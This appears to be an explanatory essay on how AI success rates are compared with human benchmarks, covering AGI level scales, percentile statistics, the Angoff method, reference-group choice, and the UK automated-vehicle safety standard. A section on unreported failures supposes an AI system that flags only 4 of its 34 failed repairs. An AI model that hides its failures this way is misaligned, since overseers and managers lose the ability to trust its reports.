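To place an AI system on a scale, someone must compare its success rate with people's and also decide which people it must match and how many of them it must beat. Published scales differ on both of those decisions, so a developer can truthfully claim several levels from one test score.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which ranks AI systems against people in five levels.

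| Level | Requirement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal or somewhat better | An unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% | Everyone |

(Level 4 was "Virtuoso" until the fifth version of the paper.)

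The scale compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill, but it doesn't define how much skill they need. For writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Most of these people do not write for a living, so a system could be Competent at writing and still be worse than nearly all journalists. If "skilled" meant professional writers, the same system might only be Emerging.

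Morris and colleagues do not always compare systems with the reference group they define. Their Expert level requires beating 90% of adults who can draw, but they estimate that DALL-E 2, a 2022 image generator, is at that level because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. Most people draw badly, so a comparison with illustrators might have put DALL-E 2 lower.

The same levels apply to general systems, which must reach the required percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to specify the share, though they expect it to be very high. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 70 of 100 tasks and is slightly better than unskilled people on the other 30. It is a Competent AGI if the required share is a simple majority, but an Emerging AGI if the required share is 90%.

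These placements are meant to inform decisions about how much autonomy to give a system. For a system that does one kind of task, Morris and colleagues expect people to use it as a tool once it is Competent, and as a consultant or collaborator once it is Expert. They add that people need not give a system as much autonomy as its abilities would allow.

### A percentile is not a success rate

Suppose ten experts take a test of 20 questions and score 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 17. An AI system scores 13, a success rate of 65%. The median expert score is 12, so the system is Competent on this test, but it fails a fixed 80% bar, which requires 16 correct answers. It would also need 16 to beat nine of the ten experts and reach the Expert level.

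The last two bars are the same only by coincidence. If the test were easier and the experts and the system all got three more answers right, the system would score 16 and pass the 80% bar. It would still beat only six of the experts, and the Expert level would now require 19. If the test were harder and everyone got five fewer right, the system would succeed only 40% of the time but still be Competent.

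Morris and colleagues suggest that reaching Expert AGI would probably reduce the risk of a system doing tasks incorrectly. An Expert system should make fewer mistakes than a Competent one on the same tasks, but it could still make many. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, the best of the 21 doctors was right 41% of the time, so a system at the 90th percentile of those doctors would have got most cases wrong.

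A percentile based on a short test can also change a lot by chance. If the system's true success rate is 65%, it will score 11 or lower on about 24% of such tests, beating at most three of the ten experts. On another 25%, it will score 15 or higher and beat at least eight.

Ten people cannot locate a 99th percentile either. If a system is better than a share $q$ of all experts, the chance that it beats every one of $n$ randomly chosen experts is

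$$q^n.$$

A system at the 90th percentile would beat all ten experts about 35% of the time, and a system at the 99th percentile about 90% of the time. Beating all ten is therefore weak evidence about which of the two levels a system has reached. To be 95% confident that a system is above the 90th percentile, testers would need it to beat 29 experts out of 29. For the 99th percentile, they would need 299 out of 299. At TasteVal's average cost of $9,123 per human attempt, 299 attempts would cost about $2.7 million for one kind of task.

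An easier option is to assume that experts' scores follow a bell curve. The 99th percentile of a curve fitted to the ten scores above is about 18.5 out of 20. But nobody in the sample scored more than 17, so this estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

Changing the reference group can move a system further than any of these errors. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the DeepMind levels as the portion of "people" a system outperforms, omitting the word "skilled". Suppose that in a group of 1,000 adults, only the ten experts know the subject, and none of the others scores above 12. A system that scores 13 then beats 996 of the 1,000, which raises it from Competent to Exceptional.

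### A well-educated adult, a top professional and an expert team

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, such as mathematics and working memory, worth up to 10 points each. A system that scores 100 is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

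GPT-5's score of 57% on this scale means that it earned 57 of 100 points across the tested abilities, not that it is better than 57% of adults or succeeds at 57% of their work. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues use their idea of a well-educated adult to choose which abilities to test, and then require all 100 points. In practice this is a fixed threshold that a real well-educated adult might miss. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind researchers criticize such efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

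*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) set a much higher bar, asking forecasters about a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that matched the median professional in each of those occupations would probably be a Competent AGI on the DeepMind scale, but would not count as AGI in this survey. A system that beat nearly all professionals in all but one of those occupations would not count either.

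Small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey that asked AI experts about two similar-sounding milestones. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The website Keep the Future Human uses the term AGI for several levels. A "weak" AGI performs at the average human level, a "partial" AGI performs most tasks at expert level, and a "full" AGI is a level above both. The site gives OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples of weak AGI, and suggests that o3 with suitable tools might be a partial AGI, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

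Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, combines fixed numerical thresholds with comparisons to human professionals. He scores systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory and generality. The requirements for "Full AGI" include a score of at least 0.9 on planning, parity with human professionals across all families of tasks, and costs competitive with those of a team of experts.

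Even the fixed numbers can depend on people. To get a score between 0 and 1, Chojecki takes a raw result $r$, a lower anchor $L$ and an upper anchor $U$, and calculates

$$\frac{r-L}{U-L},$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The lower anchor might be a well-tuned AI model, and the upper one either the performance of an expert team or the highest possible score. For generality, the raw result is the share of task families in which the system does well enough.

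Suppose the lower anchor is 40% of task families, an expert team manages 80% and the system manages 76%. With the expert team as the upper anchor, the system scores $0.36/0.40=0.9$ and just meets the Full AGI threshold for generality. With 100% as the upper anchor, it scores $0.36/0.60=0.6$, enough only for the level below, "Baby AGI". Chojecki's two descriptions of Full AGI conflict in the first case, because the system meets his numerical threshold while still behind the expert team, but his written definition requires parity.

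Scales also differ in how much a single weakness matters. Chojecki combines the axes with a geometric mean, so a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, which gives GPT-5 57%. A geometric mean would give it 0%, because it scored zero for memory storage.

### One AI model under five bars

Microsoft's diagnosis study provides enough data to compare one AI model against several bars. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly without Microsoft's panel system.

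| Bar | Required success rate | Verdict on o3 (78.6%) | Source of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 50% | 50% | Pass | Chosen in advance |
| Fixed, 80% | 80% | Narrow fail | Chosen in advance |
| Average person | Unknown | No verdict | No data |
| Typical expert | 19.9% | Pass | Average of 21 generalist doctors |
| Best expert | 41% | Pass | Best of the same 21 doctors |

In this test, the best doctor scored below both fixed thresholds. Requiring o3 to beat every doctor is therefore an easier standard than requiring it to be right half the time, even though it sounds stricter.

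The bar for the average person is missing because the study tested only doctors. Laypeople would presumably get almost none of the cases right, so o3 would pass, but that is a guess. The "typical expert" row is also incomplete, because the study has no figure for specialists or for doctors using their usual reference sources. If a specialist with a textbook would get 85% of these cases right, o3 would fail the specialist's bar despite passing the generalist's.

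o3 narrowly fails the 80% bar, but the test is too imprecise to show whether its true success rate is above 80%. By the usual formula for sampling error, that rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 83%.

On the DeepMind scale, o3 is clearly at least Competent at this test if the reference group is generalists without reference sources. It is harder to establish that o3 is Expert, because beating all 21 doctors shows with 95% confidence only that a system is better than about 87% of such doctors, even if the 21 were a random sample. A higher placement is likely, since a doctor would have to be nearly twice as accurate as the best of the 21 to match o3. But placing o3 at the Exceptional level would still require guessing about doctors whom nobody tested.

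Matching the typical expert is much easier than reaching 50% in the diagnosis study, but harder than reaching 80% on the MMLU exam. GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% passes both fixed bars but falls short of the experts' estimated 89.8%.

### Asking judges to set the pass mark

Professional examinations face a similar problem. An examining board cannot fail every candidate below the median, because that would fail half of any group, even a group of good doctors. But a fixed pass mark of 80% becomes harder to reach whenever the board writes a difficult exam.

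Many boards use the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experienced professionals first agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like, meaning someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, question by question, the probability that such a candidate would answer correctly. The board averages the judges' estimates for each question and adds up the averages. With $J$ judges, $k$ questions and $p_{ij}$ for judge $j$'s estimate on question $i$, the pass mark is

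$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_{ij}.$$

Testers could use the same method for AI systems. Here are invented estimates for the three office tasks from the opening example.

| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine form-filling | 98% | 97% | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Debugging | 50% | 45% | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Hard troubleshooting | 20% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 40% |

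The averages add up to 1.57 tasks out of 3, a pass mark of about 52%. The AI system averages 67% and passes, although it is less reliable at form-filling than a barely competent worker. Testers who care about each kind of work can instead use each average as a separate pass mark, and the system then fails at form-filling.

This approach is attractive where human trials are too expensive, as they are for tasks that take people a week or more. Like a human-relative threshold, it adjusts the bar to each task's difficulty, but it avoids the effects of pay schemes, boredom and faulty computers. METR did something similar for the AIME mathematics competition by estimating a strong entrant's chance of solving each question. The main difference is the reference group, since a strong entrant sets a much higher bar than a barely competent one.

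The judges are guessing, and experts can easily forget how hard a task is for someone less experienced and so set the bar too high. If each judge overestimated the imaginary worker's chances by an average of 15 points, the pass mark would rise to about 67% and the AI system would narrowly fail. Examining boards often show judges how real candidates did on some of the questions and let them revise their estimates. AI testers could do the same with a small human trial. They could also report how much the judges disagree, to show whether the pass mark is precise enough to decide a close result.

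The method is of little use when even the judges do not know what competent work looks like. Few people have enough experience with year-long research projects to estimate how often a barely competent researcher would succeed at a given one.

### Choosing a favourable reference group

On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. Nobody could check whether Huang was right, because he hadn't stated a bar for AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* compares his claim to marketing.

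Aguilera Briones argues that this is a general problem with definitions of AGI based on outperforming people. These definitions usually don't specify which humans they mean, and in his view their apparent success depends on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". A system that does worse than experts can still do better than the average adult, and one that does worse than the average adult on some tasks can do better on others. Someone who has already seen the results can choose a comparison that the system wins.

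Aguilera Briones's main example is the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reference group but require a system to match that adult across all ten abilities. In the 2024 and 2025 evidence that Aguilera Briones considers, AI systems do better than the adult on many tasks but still have serious weaknesses, so they pass the first test and fail the second. Because both tests refer to a "well-educated adult", the first sounds as demanding as the second.

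Aguilera Briones constructed this claim himself from arguments he considers common, so it may be weaker than what a careful proponent would say. He also chose and scored the competing definitions alone, and he acknowledges that other raters might score them differently. He marks down the DeepMind levels because the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, which seems slightly misdirected, since that link is the clearest part of the scale. The scale is less clear about which adults count as skilled and which tasks a system has to do.

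He proposes that a claim should specify its reference group, its tasks and its rule for certifying success. The threshold should be fixed before the test. Later changes should apply only to new results, with a public record that lets readers interpret the old ones. ARC Prize came fairly close to this when it replaced the second-best player with the median player in ARC-AGI-3, because it explained the change and reported the effect on scores.

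Advance disclosure would prevent the developer in the ten-expert example from testing first and then choosing between "better than the median expert" and "better than 99% of adults". It would also show who had the power to choose the bar, which can matter a great deal when money depends on whether a system meets it. According to Aguilera Briones, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel verified it. The companies changed the terms in April 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and removing technological milestones from the remaining payment arrangements.

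A developer could still announce an easy comparison in advance, such as a test against generalists who cannot look anything up. Announcing it early would let critics object before they knew the result, but it would not make the comparison a good bar for judging whether a system could replace specialists.

Critics can choose a convenient bar too. Forrester complains that independent critics keep raising the standard for AGI. He points out that Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but later argued from a list of ten requirements in a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts that a strict definition is as much a choice as a lenient one. If critics also had to state their bar before the test, a system that met it would have a much stronger claim to that level.

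## Whether human performance is the right bar

Even a bar chosen before the test can be a bad one. The case for using the human success rate has three premises:

1. People can be able to do a task even if they often fail at it.
2. How often someone must succeed to count as able depends on how often skilled people succeed.
3. Employers and clients already rely on people who succeed at these rates.

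If all of this is true, an AI system that succeeds as often as skilled people should also count as able to do the task.

### Able people often fail

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last revised 2025) gives hitting a Major League fastball as an example of a rare and notable ability. A very good professional batter gets a hit in only about 30% of official at-bats, and even the best batters in the world would fail a fixed 50% bar on this measure, yet nobody would say that they cannot hit. The example slightly overstates the case against such a bar, because a well-struck ball that a fielder catches usually counts as a failure. Good batters would succeed much more often if success meant only making contact with the ball.

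A single attempt does not prove or disprove an ability. The encyclopedia describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt but presumably still had the ability to make it. Likewise, anyone can roll a six with a fair die by luck. The philosopher Mandelkern describes the conflict behind such cases. Doing something seems to show that you are able to do it, but being able also seems to require control, which a fluke lacks. Testers have the same difficulty when an AI system solves a task once in eight attempts.

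Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, deals with both kinds of case by counting. On her account, someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough share of the relevant situations in which they intend to. If $I$ is the size of the set of those situations and $P$ is the size of the part in which they succeed, then

$$\frac{P}{I}$$

has to be "sufficiently high". This is close to a success rate, except that it includes possible situations that never actually happen. A person's record is only evidence about the wider rate, just as 50 test attempts are only evidence of how often an AI system would succeed.

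Jaster's ratio counts only cases where the person intends to do the task. A baseliner who drops a task because another one pays better has arguably stopped intending to do it, so the ratio would leave out that attempt. AI systems may not intend anything, but testers can instead count the situations in which someone gives the system the task.

### Who decides what is sufficient?

Jaster thinks the sufficient share varies with the context, so she does not name one. She compares ability to height, since a tall two-year-old is much shorter than a tall basketball player. Similarly, a batter who gets a hit 30% of the time is good because hardly anyone does better, but he would be a poor batter if most professionals managed 60%.

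But her main example does not depend on other people's performance. Someone who has driven only once or twice can truthfully say they can drive when a car needs moving across an empty car park, but not when it needs moving across a crowded city, because more could go wrong there. If every driver in a city ran someone over on one trip in ten, we would say that nobody there could drive safely, even though they were all equally good.

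Jaster's account therefore counts against a universal bar of 80%, but it does not establish that human performance must set the bar. The purpose of the task can set it instead. The philosophical paper *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes abilities as stable features of ourselves that we can rely on in many different situations, which gives a reason to care about purpose. A company cannot plan around a repair that works 25% of the time, even if no programmer could do better.

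### Relying on people who fail

In the opening example, programmers succeed at 60% of debugging tasks and the AI system at 66%. A company that is content to give this work to the programmers would be inconsistent if it rejected the system for failing too often.

It seems right that a success rate companies accept from human experts can also be acceptable from AI, but this is a narrow point. Companies sometimes accept a low success rate only because they have no better option, and they stop accepting it once one appears. They also rely on more than a programmer's success rate. A programmer has colleagues who check the work, can admit to being stuck, and is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake as every other programmer. Most objections to the human bar concern how AI differs from people in these respects.

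### Comparing work after review

Many organisations check work before they use it, so an individual's success rate understates the quality of what they deliver. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the programmers' faulty repairs and sends them back for one more try, which again succeeds 60% of the time. The company ends up with a working repair in

$$0.6+0.4\times0.8\times0.6\approx79\%$$

of cases. An AI system that succeeds 66% of the time beats the programmers, but if the company used it without review, its results would get worse.

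The system's work could also be reviewed. With the same reviewer and one more try, its success rate rises to about 84%, again higher than the programmers' rate, if the reviewer is equally good at spotting the system's errors. If the reviewer catches only 40% of them, perhaps because the faulty code looks tidier, the system's reviewed success rate is about 75%, which is lower than the programmers' rate. For a company that reviews all its work, the reviewed rates are the right ones to compare, and testers cannot calculate them from the unreviewed rates alone.

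### Failures that nobody reports

Failures do less damage when the person responsible says so. Suppose the programmers admit to being stuck in 30 of their 40 failures per 100 tasks, while the AI system reports only 4 of its 34. If neither ever raises a false alarm, a manager who trusts every repair that comes without a warning gets these results:

| Per 100 tasks | Programmers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
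| Working repairs | 60 | 66 |
| Reported failures | 30 | 4 |
| Unreported failures | 10 | 30 |
| Share of unflagged repairs that work | 86% | 69% |

The system has the higher success rate, but the manager would be better off with the programmers.

Jaster mentions the philosopher Millikan's suggestion that people can get better at something by learning when not to try, but leaves it out of her own theory to keep the theory simple. The suggestion is too important for AI systems to leave out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that current tests mostly reward confident, definitive answers, which gives developers little reason to build systems that admit uncertainty.

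Supporters of the human bar can reply that people often fail to notice their mistakes too. The students who forgot to include an email address in the WebArena trial presumably thought they had finished. Testers can also count unreported failures separately and require the system to have no more of them than people do. This would clearly improve on a single success rate, and it would be fairer to people who give up, since stopping makes it obvious that the task is unfinished.

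### One mistake in every copy

Suppose 1,000 tax offices each employ an accountant who has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. If their mistakes are independent, about ten offices will get the rule wrong, and the chance that more than 20 will is below 0.2%. Now suppose all the offices use the same AI system, which also has a 1% chance of misreading the rule. The expected number of offices that get the rule wrong is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

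Copying also makes errors easier to fix. Respondents to a UK government call for views on self-driving vehicles listed sharing one vehicle's learning with the whole fleet among the behaviours associated only with automated vehicles. A developer could correct the tax error in every office with one update, whereas a human accountant might repeat a mistake for years. People's errors are not fully independent either, because accountants learn from the same textbooks.

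Which effect matters more depends on how quickly someone discovers the error and whether the damage is reversible. Either way, this is not a reason to prefer a fixed threshold, because a system that passes an 80% bar can also repeat its mistakes in every copy.

### Equal rates, different harm

Even if people and an AI system fail equally often, their failures can have very different consequences. Suppose each gets 5 of every 100 invoices wrong. The people's mistakes cost £50 each to correct, or £250 in total. Four of the system's mistakes also cost £50 each, but the fifth sends £10,000 to the wrong company. Jaster notes that we may judge an emergency doctor by how few patients die in her care, even if another doctor sends more patients home completely healed.

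Successes can differ in quality too. Jaster combines reliability $R$, the share of attempts that succeed, with achievement $A$, which is usually the average quality of all attempts, with failures scored as zero:

$$mR+nA.$$

The weights $m$ and $n$ depend on what matters in a given context. If people succeed 70% of the time with work of full quality, both $R$ and $A$ are 0.7. If an AI system succeeds 90% of the time with work of quality 0.6, its $R$ is 0.9 and its $A$ is 0.54. With equal weights of 0.5, the system scores 0.72 and the people score 0.70. With weights of 0.7 on quality and 0.3 on reliability, the system's score falls to about 0.65, below the people's 0.70.

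A supporter of the human bar can answer by comparing each type of failure separately and requiring that a system make £10,000 mistakes no more often than people do. This works in principle but needs a lot of data. If people make such a mistake once in 1,000 invoices, the system would have to process about 3,000 without making one before testers could be 95% confident that it is no worse.

### Tasks that people cannot do well enough

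A human bar can also excuse a system from a task because people are bad at it. This was the excuse in Yampolskiy's multiplication story, but it no longer applies if people are allowed to use a calculator.

Yampolskiy lists tasks that he believes no human could learn to do, such as telling from a photograph of the back of the eye whether someone smokes. If half of the people photographed smoke, a person and an AI system will each be right about 50% of the time by guessing, so the system would match human performance without any relevant ability. Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different, because a truly general system would have to be able to learn anything that can be learned.

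Human performance can also be too low for the purpose even when people are far better than guessing. Nobody would buy a calculator that made as many arithmetic mistakes as a skilled clerk. One solution is to require a system to meet both a human bar and a fixed minimum $c$:

$$p_{\text{AI}}(T)\ge\max\bigl(p_{\text{H}}(T),\,c\bigr).$$

A fixed minimum success rate works when the alternative to using the system is to use a better tool or leave the task undone, but works badly when the alternative is a person who does worse. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, o3 was right in 78.6% of cases and the doctors in 19.9%. If those were the only two options, a minimum of 80% would rule out o3 and leave the patients with the doctors.

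### When the test is unfair to one side

Comparing AI systems with human experts assumes that a test measures what each is capable of. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often neglect this assumption. Competence is the knowledge or capacity a person or machine has, and performance is the behaviour it produces. A superficial obstacle can make a competent person or machine perform badly, so Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which put both under equivalent constraints.

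An unfair test can understate the ability of either an AI model or the people it is compared with. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that extra demands in a task can hide what a model is capable of. For example, a model that can find a bug might fail because it must report the bug in an unfamiliar format. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring, so a long session may partly test people's stamina.

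Missing tools can have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to do it then and there. The doctors in Microsoft's study were in a similar position because they had no reference sources.

Critics can also judge AI systems against an inflated idea of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation." Someone who dismisses a system for failing 20% of the time may be assuming without evidence that people would do better. Even those who prefer a fixed threshold therefore have a good reason to run human trials, which measure how well people actually do.

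Testers should not always remove an obstacle, though. If programmers get tired during a normal working day, the mistakes they make as a result belong in a comparison of how well people and AI do the job. But if the question is whether an AI system could do something dangerous, testers should try much harder to remove obstacles, because a failure caused by an awkward format is little evidence that the system would fail in a better one.

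### The careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses a human bar. It requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

These drivers are better than average. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that average drivers include people who are impaired, distracted or drunk, as well as skilled people who are not always careful. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose careless or impaired drivers account for 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as careful ones. If the careful drivers' crash rate is 1, the average is

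$$0.9\times1+0.1\times10=1.9.$$

A vehicle with 40% fewer crashes than the average driver has a crash rate of 1.14, which is still too high to meet the bar set by a careful driver.

Whether automated vehicles make roads safer also depends on which drivers they replace. If automated taxis replaced only careful professional drivers, taxis that drove as safely as the average driver would make the roads more dangerous.

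The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law before the Act, had considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest. In a later consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it.

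The draft requires vehicles to be only as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some critics consider this standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. The Department replies that a higher one would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. This concern is reasonable if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace, because careless people would keep driving in the meantime.

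Nobody has measured the success rate of this idealised driver. The Department instead describes what the driver does, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. For one type of automated driving system, the Dutch vehicle authority defines the driver more concretely, as someone skilled enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner. Testers could recruit such people and measure how they drive.

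The Department decided against a numerical target partly because early fleets will be too small to provide enough evidence. If careful drivers had one serious crash per 10 million miles, for example, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. The Department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as them, but a vehicle could pass every test of good driving and still make mistakes that no person would. The Department acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, and the government will have to assess their performance every year.

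The Department cites research by Waymo, a US operator of driverless taxis, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The Department takes this as evidence that Waymo's vehicles are safer than the average driver, but cautions that other operators' vehicles may be less safe. With the invented figures above, a reduction that large would also make the vehicles safer than the careful driver.

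The UK standard was still a draft in June 2026. The UK Government aims to have the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

### Testing people who work with AI

Kulveit and colleagues object to testing AI mainly by pitting it against people. They argue that tests influence what developers build, so constantly asking whether AI can outperform people encourages developers to replace workers instead of helping them. They worry that this will increase inequality and devalue human skills. They think researchers should mainly ask how much more people can achieve with an AI system than without it.

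The system that succeeds most often on its own may not be the best one to work with. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and its user cannot recognise any of its errors, the pair will also be right 90% of the time. If another assistant is right only 85% of the time but its user spots and corrects two-thirds of its errors, that pair will be right 95% of the time. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues, which found that maximising an AI system's accuracy can make a team less effective because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave.

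They suggest a first test in which programmers fix real problems in public software projects. The trial would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would measure how many problems each group solved, how long the work took, and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test people's unaided skill before and after, to see whether using AI had made them better or worse programmers.

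Such trials are slow and expensive, and the results depend on the participants' skill with AI. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore screen systems first with cheap tests of AI alone, use simulated people during development, and save trials with real people mainly for systems close to release. They accept that simulations probably understate how tired, biased and varied real users are.

Their proposal supplements the human bar more than it replaces it, because researchers still have to measure how well people do alone to know whether AI helps them. Kulveit and colleagues also agree that a self-driving car needs thorough testing on its own, because a passenger may not be able to correct its mistakes in time. Their argument is much stronger for software or medicine, where people can often check an AI system's suggestions before acting on them.

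### What would count as "can do"

The debugging example shows how much these positions differ on a single system. Suppose, in addition to the earlier figures, that careful and competent programmers succeed 75% of the time and ordinary programmers using the system succeed 80% of the time.

| Standard | What it requires | Can the system debug? |
|---|---|---|
| People who now do the work | At least 60% | Yes, 66% |
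| People's work after review | At least 79% | Yes if the reviewer catches 80% of its errors (84%), no if 40% (75%) |
| People's unreported failures | At most 10 per 100 tasks | No, 30 |
| Careful and competent programmer | At least 75% | No, 66% |
| Fixed rate | At least 80% | No, 66% |
| Working with people | Better together than either alone | Yes, 80% against 60% and 66% |

The last row shows that the system is useful to programmers, but not that it could take over their work. A company could therefore have good reason to buy it for its programmers while having equally good reason not to let it repair the billing software unsupervised.
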